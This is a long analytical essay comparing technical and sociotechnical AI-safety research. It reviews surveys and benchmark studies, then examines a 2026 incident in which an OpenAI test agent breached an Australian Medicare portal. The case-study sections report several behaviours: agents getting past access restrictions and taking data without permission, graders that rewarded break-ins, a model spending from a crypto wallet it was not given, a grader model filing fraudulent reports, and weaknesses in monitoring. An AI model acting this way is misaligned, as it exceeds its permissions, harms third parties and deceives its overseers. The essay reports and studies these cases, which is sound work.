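Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, offer their thesis as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which is much slower than laboratories improve it. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity as normal too. Narayanan's slides for a talk titled *AI as Normal Technology* list the stages: researchers invent a method, such as the language model; companies build products with it; individuals try them; and organisations eventually change how they work. Narayanan adds that evaluating a model doesn't show whether the products are useful. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar complaint.

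The economic evidence up to spring 2026 fits the thesis. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with its account of jobs. Economic growth in the United States was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. But the same figures are compatible with gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues wouldn't expect people to lose their influence before AI had replaced much of their work. Evidence could distinguish the two accounts only later, if adoption went far enough to show whether people keep their influence.

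A sudden rise in productivity or unemployment soon after a new capability appeared would count against the prediction of gradual effects. The evidence would be stronger if AI agents had removed the obstacles themselves, for example by redesigning a company's procedures in weeks instead of the years its managers would have needed. It is less clear what would refute the thesis as a whole. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the thesis's core as a causal framework, not a forecast of particular impacts, and calls it "a very weak claim". Such a claim is easier to defend but provides less support for any particular policy.

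Kapoor and Narayanan treat misuse separately, because criminals can use AI without waiting for a slow organisation to adopt it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well societies can withstand attacks. Growth and employment figures aren't evidence of either. Better evidence would be how many attacks succeed, and whether schools and hospitals fix flaws in their software before criminals exploit them.

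### Restriction, resilience and catastrophe

Thompson disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about how governments should respond to AI's risks. Even developers don't know in advance what a new model will be able to do, and Thompson thinks this justifies extraordinary action by governments, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, by which they mean helping all of society resist attacks and recover from them. For example, governments could pay experts to find weaknesses in hospitals' software, or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

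They argue that restriction punishes companies for what criminals might do and often bypasses the normal democratic process. Governments have also tried it before with poor results. In the 1990s the United States limited the export of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals. The government later dropped most of the limits, and encryption now protects online banking. Restricting AI might also achieve little, because models that anyone can download were only months behind the best commercial ones.

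A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They also concede that resilience needs many public bodies to cooperate, which the US government has not been good at. Their argument is partly about what governments should be able to do, so Thompson could reasonably ask what to do until governments can do it.

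The four accounts disagree most about catastrophe. Kasirzadeh thinks that ordinary-looking changes could lead to one, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Farrell and colleagues say that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from real problems, though they allow that future systems might be more like agents. Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse seriously but reject the view that AI is a separate and possibly superintelligent species.

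This affects how much we can expect from resilience. A hospital can recover from a cyberattack if its staff, its suppliers and the government still want it to work for patients. Kasirzadeh describes how the capacity to recover might wear away. Kulveit and colleagues describe a problem that resilience might not fix at all, in which institutions keep working well and recover quickly from every attack but no longer serve the people who depend on them.

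## How far published research bears out the charge

The charge of instrumental treatment is partly a claim about what researchers do, so evidence can count for or against it. Ahmed and colleagues observed one community, and Bareis and colleagues read 81 papers about catastrophe. Others have surveyed researchers or sorted thousands of papers by topic and author. None of these studies was designed to test the charge, so each can detect only part of what critics mean by it: giving social scientists a service role, turning society into a quantity in a design, or valuing institutions and publics only for their effect on a technical aim.

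### What researchers value and what they do

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues at Toronto and McGill surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The sample included 32 technical researchers, who mostly train, test or examine models, and 26 sociotechnical researchers from fields such as psychology and STS. The rest worked on governance or philosophy. The questions were about "human research", which means collecting data directly from people through experiments, surveys, interviews or fieldwork.

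In every discipline, people valued human research more highly than they practised it. Part of this gap may come from the wording, because one question asked how often they did such research and the other asked how far they would take it up, or how useful it would be if they did. It is easier to call something useful than to do it, so a similar gap would probably appear outside research too.

The comparison between disciplines is more informative, because everyone judged the same four risks: programmers losing their skills, smaller languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For each risk, they rated the usefulness of several methods, some involving people and some not. To reduce biased decisions, for example, researchers could test whether a more transparent system helps human judges decide fairly, or they could build mathematical fairness constraints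 into the model.

Bo and colleagues estimate that when a risk was serious and already present, sociotechnical researchers preferred the methods that involve people by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers (p = .017). If the two groups had the same preference, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 17 times in a thousand.

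So technical researchers seem to value research involving people less, but they don't reject it. On the same estimates, they still preferred methods that involve people by about 0.4 points for a serious present risk, but only by about 0.1 for a serious future one such as extinction. Sociotechnical researchers' preference also weakened for future risks, which makes sense because researchers can't interview people about harm they haven't yet experienced.

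Respondents also rated what kept them from doing human research on a scale from 0 to 4. The biggest obstacles were lack of time, which averaged 2.6, and lack of funding, at 2.3. Doubts about whether such studies are useful or robust averaged only 1.2, and technical researchers rated them no higher than sociotechnical researchers did. Not knowing how to run such studies was a bigger obstacle for technical researchers (1.9) than for sociotechnical researchers (0.9). One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to give up a $300,000 study after losing a grant.

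Much of the gap therefore exists simply because people do the research they have the resources and skills to do. But status matters too. One woman who does theoretical work feared that if she ran human studies, colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research".

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference on safe and ethical AI, whose attendees had chosen to mix with other disciplines. Only seven of the 93 participants worked in industry, where much of the research on the most capable models takes place. Technical researchers who avoid such conferences may well value human research less, so the real difference could be larger than the study found.

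The survey offers some indirect evidence about the service role. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the other researchers did, but the survey didn't record who chose the question in those collaborations. It also can't show whether researchers reduce society to a quantity, or why they value institutions, because someone can do a lot of research on people and still treat them as a means to an end. The debate experiments, for example, tested hundreds of people, but mainly to measure how well they could judge machines.

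### Human-washing

More studies with human participants would not necessarily answer the critics. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", or including people superficially so that research looks valid when it isn't. Suppose a company asks thirty students whether a medical chatbot's answers seem safe, then announces that it has validated the chatbot with human users. The students aren't the patients at risk, and an answer can seem safe and still be wrong. If conferences required human participants before researchers were trained to study them well, they would probably get more studies like this one.

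Bo and colleagues also criticise uplift studies, which are randomised trials of how much AI improves what people can do. These trials take place in controlled conditions and usually report an average effect, so they reveal little about how harm comes about or how the people affected experience it. The criticism is fair if uplift studies are the only human research a field accepts. But a government that wants to know whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work needs a controlled comparison, and interviews couldn't replace it.

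### What a safety score measures

Several of the interviewees, including technical ones, complained that popular tests lack construct validity. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), for example, the construct, or attribute to be measured, is a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. If a model scored well on a test of this by refusing every question that mentions poison, including one from a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach, the score would measure how the model reacts to a word.

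*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sets out several kinds of evidence needed to check construct validity. The tasks should cover the whole subject. Scores should agree with other measures of the same thing, differ from measures of different things, and predict what the model does in real use. Getting the same score on repeated tests is not enough, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

A prior question is whether the construct exists. A model might reliably refuse to help build a bomb but readily help to harass a colleague. It would then have at least two tendencies, and a single "refusal" score would describe neither. HELM Safety, a well-known set of tests, averages five benchmarks into one number, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is.

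A safety score can also hide disagreement between people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found technical and sociotechnical shortcomings. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), 94% of the benchmarks disclosed uncertainty about how to label their items, and developers often handled this by requiring a minimum level of agreement and dropping borderline cases. If five raters split three to two over whether a joke about religion is harmful, and the rule requires four to agree, the joke is dropped, and a model can get a perfect score without being tested on such cases.

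This is good evidence that researchers lose something when they turn society into a quantity, but safety researchers aren't unusual in this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that many defined their constructs unclearly or in contested ways. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of the benchmarks in that review relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever examples were easy to get. The problem seems to come from how the whole AI field tests its models, and some technical researchers are trying to fix it.

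### Whose values the papers specify

Dönmez and Falenska provide the most direct evidence on how research treats society as a quantity. They searched the abstracts of 37,260 papers on language technology from 2022 to 2025 and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two keywords such as "alignment", "moral" or "preferences". Removing unrelated topics left 790. Three readers found that 497 of these were actually about alignment, of which 281 dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus. The table groups those 281 by how they frame alignment.

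| Alignment as | Papers |
|---|---|
| Optimising a model against preferences | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals or cultures | 66 |
| Reducing bias and unfairness | 45 |
| Safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests | 32 |
| Fitting individual users | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Factual and consistent answers | 17 |

Preference optimisation is the largest group, but nearly three-quarters of the papers use another approach. Vagueness is a more general problem. When the readers recorded what each paper's method was meant to align, they used the label "underspecified" most often. Researchers working on safety constraints often took their standards from existing datasets without checking whose standards these were. For example, a team in Jakarta might measure how often a model refuses harmful prompts from a list written in California. The result would be precise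 but might not reflect what Indonesians consider harmful.

The figures of 75 and 32 are approximate because a program grouped the papers by the words in their abstracts. Dönmez and Falenska closely read all 66 papers on values, morals and cultures, but in the other groups they read closely only representative papers and ones that already looked ambiguous. Their statement that papers often leave values and populations unspecified is therefore an informed judgement, not a measured rate. They also searched only one archive, and much of the work on preference training appears at machine learning conferences or in company reports.

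The sample leaves out papers without a sociotechnical focus, so it can't show how common these habits are in alignment research as a whole. If anything, this selection strengthens the critics' case, because the included papers are the most likely to be written by people who think carefully about society. The review contains almost no evidence about the service role or about why researchers value institutions.

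Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers ground their choices in social-science theory. For instance, they suggest that developers adapt a chatbot to different places using Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which score countries on traits such as tolerance of uncertainty. A sociologist might object that a national average still reduces people to a number, and that theory, too, is now being used to serve engineering. Dönmez and Falenska partly anticipate this, since they advise treating such scores as hypotheses and accept that no theory can determine which values should govern a system. Their advice would still be an improvement, because people can more easily object to the choice of a population when it is stated.

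### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied the safety and ethics camps using papers they selected from a pool of 102,329, first with keyword lists and then with a language model. Their main result was that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp.

That figure seems to leave many people out. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had both safety and ethics keywords in their work. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are within their own camp. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, this implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591, or 83.1%, are within a camp. This sum has no separate category for authors who used both kinds of keywords, so Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded them or assigned each of them to a camp.

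The divide still looks real, because random pairing between two camps of roughly these sizes would keep only about half of collaborations inside a camp. Roytburg and Miller's claim that a small elite holds the camps together is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, whichever camp they belong to.

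The sample excludes preprints and company reports. It also can't detect any form of instrumental treatment, because authorship doesn't show what each author contributed. A sociologist who wrote a paper with an engineer might only have recruited the raters, and a paper by two engineers might still take a city's residents seriously.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and combined the two fields' concerns. It put 95.4% of the papers in a category called "disengagement".

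Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, which is a much harsher claim than their measurements support. A paper about how a robot should cope with a faulty sensor, for example, may have no reason to mention ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no comparable figure for other neighbouring fields, such as surgery and public health. The omission is also mutual, since 60% of safety papers never refer to ethics and 75% of ethics papers never refer to safety. The scores are somewhat uncertain too, because when they checked 272 papers, agreement was only moderate until they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments.

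Another of the review's findings fits the charge better. Both fields study how to learn people's values and preferences, but participatory methods, in which the people affected help to design or judge a system, are almost entirely absent from the safety papers. This is evidence that safety researchers treat the public mainly as a source of data and rarely give people a part in the work. The evidence is fairly rough because one person sorted the papers by reading titles and abstracts. The review also set aside "sociotechnical AI safety" as a category of its own, so it can't show how far that newer work differs.

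Papers that bring the two fields together mostly discuss values. None of the 59 papers that properly joined the two fields' problems dealt with robustness against attack, compared with a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the other field. This seems like a missed opportunity, because some methods for reducing toxic language have also biased models against marginalised groups, which is the kind of harm that ethics researchers study.

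### What safety papers are about

Few of the 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) directly discuss existential risk, although critics often describe AI safety as a field fixed on human extinction. The review sorted the papers into eight groups by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a program that learns to recognise tumours from scans, some of which are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as a system that tampers with its own reward, and included the few papers on existential risk.

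The search terms explain some of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and many people who write about robust classifiers would not say they work in AI safety. Bareis and colleagues searched for existential risk and found speculation about the future. Neither sample represents the community that Ahmed studied, which publishes much of its work on forums.

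The search also ended in November 2023, before most of today's research on AI agents. Its results are still good evidence that technical work on safety is broader than its reputation suggests, and that people can do this work without believing that AI might end humanity.

Counting topics doesn't answer the charge of instrumental treatment, though, because it can't show whether researchers gave anyone a service role or how they represented society in a design. A researcher who studies mislabelled scans may pay no more attention to hospitals than one who studies extinction. Words about people, health, society and trust formed the largest cluster of terms in the titles and abstracts, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh interpret that cluster as the motivation for the research. The methods were mostly algorithms tested on data or in simulations.

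Counting papers cannot show whether researchers value the public only as a means to a technical aim, because researchers seldom give their reasons in papers. One could instead survey them, for instance by asking whether a town should have a vote on a new AI system even if the vote would not change the chance of an accident. Researchers who said no would be treating the public instrumentally, at least in that case, and any who said yes would be counterexamples to the charge.

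### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

A related claim is that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI already does. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all three.

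Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after an adjustment for the large number of hypotheses (p = .051), and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

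The paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, read a handful of headlines once, in 2024. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. On a rating scale, people can also give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, whereas money and parliamentary time are limited. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also can't detect instrumental treatment in any form, because they studied the public's worries and not researchers' methods.

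The evidence about institutions is mixed. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, the number of safety and ethics papers grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and the two camps produced almost equal numbers over the whole period, so ethics research has clearly not disappeared from conferences. However, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found a shift inside companies. Their paper, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and paid less attention to problems such as bias in deployed models.

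Fear of extinction may not be the reason for that shift, because alignment and testing also make a product easier to sell. The second International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy when it narrowed its scope to the most capable systems. This could be crowding out, or it could be a sensible division of labour with other bodies. Tracking a fixed budget would be a better test. If a foundation or a ministry began to pay for work on extinction risk, its accounts could show whether the money came from research on discrimination, other technical work, or something unrelated to AI.

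## One incident under a technical and a sociotechnical assessment

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The direct harm seems to have been small, but the case is useful because it requires explaining both why a model did something its developer did not want and why two large organisations then took three months to get the news to the prime minister's office.

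### From the breach to the announcement

OpenAI was training and testing a model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics, but the model got past the portal's restrictions and also retrieved non-public files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

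Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, sets out the dates in order.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the Medicare portal |
| July | OpenAI reveals that its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and begins to review old test runs |
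| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |

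OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the report took another nine to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Those weeks of checking did not settle the facts. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but OpenAI's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), said the model had retrieved some. The statement also apologised for the breach and for the response to it.

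### The technical assessment

A technical researcher would start with the agent, which had a legitimate task, met a barrier and looked for a way round it. By the definitions in Google DeepMind's safety plan, this was misalignment if the model knew its developer would not want what it was doing, and a mistake if it did not. The model's written reasoning might help to show which. In a similar case from June, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that this model questioned several times whether its actions were ethical and then went ahead, which makes it hard to call the download a mistake.

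The next question is what the training rewarded. Another AI model graded the hospital bed task and marked some answers correct without consistently flagging how the agent had obtained them. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions honestly and another 20 by breaking in somewhere. If the grader catches a quarter of the break-ins and gives no points for them, the model scores 75 by breaking in and 60 by answering only the questions it can answer honestly. The grader would have to deduct more than three points for each break-in it caught for honesty to score higher. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, similarly recommends in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that companies test the routes agents take as well as the results.

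OpenAI has since made several technical changes. It says it has improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such runs. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that an alarm now sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that this had allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, though it is only one case.

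Monitors can fail too. On the day Kwon spoke, one of OpenAI's grader models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses.

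A technical assessment would therefore recommend keeping unfinished agents away from other people's systems, grading how they reach an answer, monitoring them as they work and letting outsiders test the monitors. These are probably the most valuable remedies in the case, because an alarm that stopped the run could have prevented the breach. But if the alarm had come too late and nothing else had changed, OpenAI might still have waited a month to send an email and then sent it to the wrong inbox.

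### The sociotechnical assessment

A sociotechnical assessment would start with who put the agent on the internet and why. OpenAI's staff hoped to make their models more useful by testing an unfinished one on other people's working websites, much as Uber tested its cars on public streets in Tempe. No customer had asked the agent to do anything, and the people responsible for the websites had not agreed to take part.

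Australian law now requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, as TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) explains, but OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the inquiry that reporting their own agents' breaches to the authorities was voluntary. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the government's goodwill, because it had agreed to be the main buyer of computing power from a large data centre that was awaiting clearance. That interest could have given it a reason to keep quiet, or to disclose the breach before someone else found out. There is no public evidence that it affected the timing of the disclosure.

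There is better evidence that information did not reach the people who needed it, the kind of broken feedback hazard analysis looks for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and did not mention the breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, Kwon said Altman did not know about it, although others in the company did.

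Kwon also told the inquiry that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and so had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This is the closest the case comes to directly supporting the critics. Because staff saw the breach as a software flaw, they thought to tell the people who fix software, and did not consider that a government might want to know that a foreign company's agent had been inside its health system. But the evidence is one executive's explanation after the event, and Kwon also said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first.

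The company's incentives can't explain the whole delay, though. Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. The agency also has a poor record of reporting breaches promptly, and OpenAI was fairly quick by comparison. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency had to report to the privacy regulator over seven financial years. The agency reported 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of them.

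It is harder to say who bore the harm. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to find out what had happened, and Medicare may have lost some public trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) mentions a survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but the survey dates from August, before the public knew about the breach. A survey that asked people before and after the news whether they trusted Medicare with their records would have been more useful. At the inquiry, Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible, since criminals can use agents too, but it means that organisations that did not run the test would pay for some of the protection.

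This assessment leads mostly to recommendations about institutions, and the government has adopted several of them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. The government plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or to allow independent checks of their models. It may also make it an offence for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI is unlikely to face charges, since the police have received no formal report of a crime and have not opened an investigation.

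The sociotechnical assessment does not explain why the agent did not stop at the barrier. Nobody could learn that from the company's organisation chart or the government's emails. The proposed offence also depends on technical knowledge, because a court can't decide which steps were reasonable unless someone can say which steps work. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models and investigating incidents.

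### Nineteen published incidents

OpenAI's models have been involved in many incidents besides the Medicare breach. By 16 October the company had published reports on 19 incidents in which its models misbehaved. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

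Other companies have had similar problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's own reports on its models. It leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour, which a sceptic can dismiss as tricks. Nobody was trying to make the Medicare agent break in, so that objection doesn't apply to it.

These cases make it very hard to call autonomous misbehaviour merely speculative. Critics who use that word usually have human extinction in mind, and an agent that breaks into a website to look up spending on skin medicine is weak evidence about that risk. But some steps in the more alarming scenarios, such as ignoring a restriction or concealing a mistake, have now happened in practice. Bareis and colleagues' view that policymakers need not prioritise such worries looks much harder to defend than it did when they searched the literature in 2024.

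The number 19 doesn't measure how common the problem is, because OpenAI searched billions of training and test runs and published a selection. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that the company itself warned that the reports are not evidence of frequency, and that it acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. The selection also depends on the rules for publishing. The first six reports under OpenAI's new framework appeared six days after the email to Australia and did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests the breach was left out because the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track".

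One omission resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. In the spring OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki. Company officials decided not to disclose this, partly because it was similar to behaviour they had already reported. But a second case is a reason for more concern, because it suggests the first was not a fluke.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

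On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, which was examining the hack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak reported being told, with no details and nothing in writing, that the reason for the firing was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni gave a similar account and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and let its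 safety staff talk openly with outside colleagues.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, the company refers to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described but does not specify it. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

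Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. METR's test of the monitoring system came out two weeks later, so the dismissals did not end all cooperation, though the testers may have done much of the work beforehand.

Under either account, technical safety work depends on organisational conditions. If the researchers are right, a company can remove the people through whom outsiders learn about its failures. If OpenAI is right, outside testing needs rules about confidential information that both sides understand and trust, and those rules failed. Neither account refutes the argument for separable technical work, because the weaknesses METR found are real regardless of who employs the researchers, but METR could find them only because OpenAI gave it access.

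The dispute over monitoring supports the same conclusion. Korbak had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to follow its agents' reasoning. Investigators relied on that ability in the cryptocurrency case, where the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission. OpenAI agrees with the three that keeping models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry. If a rival could gain an advantage by training models whose reasoning nobody can read, even this technical safeguard depends on an agreement between competitors.

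### Where the analysis should stop

An engineer might accept all this and still find the sociotechnical approach impractical. The assessment above started with an agent and extended to a company, an inbox and a data centre. It could have gone on to competition between AI companies or Australia's relations with the United States, and the method has no obvious rule for where to stop.

Selbst and colleagues advise analysts to include at least one social element and to state what is left out, but this doesn't tell them when to stop adding factors. A reasonable rule would be to stop when another factor wouldn't change what anyone should do. The analysis can leave out the data centre, because a fixed reporting deadline is a good remedy whether or not OpenAI was thinking about planning permission. It must include the inbox, because a deadline achieves little if nobody reads the report. Technical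 analysis needs a similar rule, since an engineer could trace the agent's behaviour back through every document in its training data.

Some researchers have drawn up lists that limit the search for causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which also draws on system safety, sorts the causes of an incident into features of the system, such as its training data; features of the context, such as malicious instructions that reach the agent; and errors in the agent's understanding, such as misreading a request. It also specifies which records companies should keep for investigators. These lists make an investigation manageable, but the examples all concern what happens in or near the agent, and an investigator who kept to them might never examine the inbox.

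*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven dimensions of a reporting system, including who submits reports, who receives them, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens afterwards. Asking who receives the reports would have drawn attention to the inbox, and anonymity matters to employees who fear dismissal. A list like this works for a defined incident, but it would help much less with the gradual effects on institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where it isn't clear who could act.

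### How much is too much

Engineers can also complain that the critics offer advice such as "consider the incentives" but no numerical thresholds. A monitoring system needs a threshold to trigger an alarm.

Many of the critics would reply that institutions should set the numbers, and some institutions already have. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a European Union code that gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the five-day rule had applied in Australia and the Medicare breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, more than three weeks before it did.

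The example also shows a weakness in the reply. The European deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of the incident, so the 54 days in which OpenAI had not noticed the breach would not have counted. A company that monitored its agents less would get more time. The rule therefore needs an accompanying duty to monitor, and engineers would have to define adequate monitoring. Fixed categories also leave gaps, since the takeover of the disused wiki fits neither category.

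The engineers don't have the thresholds either. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company still plans to develop more objective criteria for disclosure with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Kwon went further at the inquiry and said that "the representatives of society need to make more decisions". This concedes a good deal to Dobbe and Nelson, who want decisions about safety to be open to the public, though it is also convenient for OpenAI, which has just made a bad decision.

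### Too slow for the technology

The objection about speed is harder to answer. The breach happened in June. OpenAI had new monitoring in place by early October, but the government did not announce its plans until November, and the law will not reach parliament until 2027. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

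Critics can reply that legislation is the slowest social remedy and that others are quick. After the breach, OpenAI decided to notify affected organisations at once, even before it fully understood what had happened. That change needed no law or new software, and it probably contributed as much as the new alarm did to the 48-hour warning to New South Wales. A government could likewise publish the name of an official who takes such calls. Technical work isn't always fast either, since more than half the delay in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI noticed anything.

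The reply works for reporting, where a few days' delay is often tolerable, but not for stopping a ten-hour attack, which would end more than two days before even a 72-hour deadline expired. Only safeguards that are already running could help during such an attack, though people can still decide beforehand what those safeguards should block and who may switch them off.
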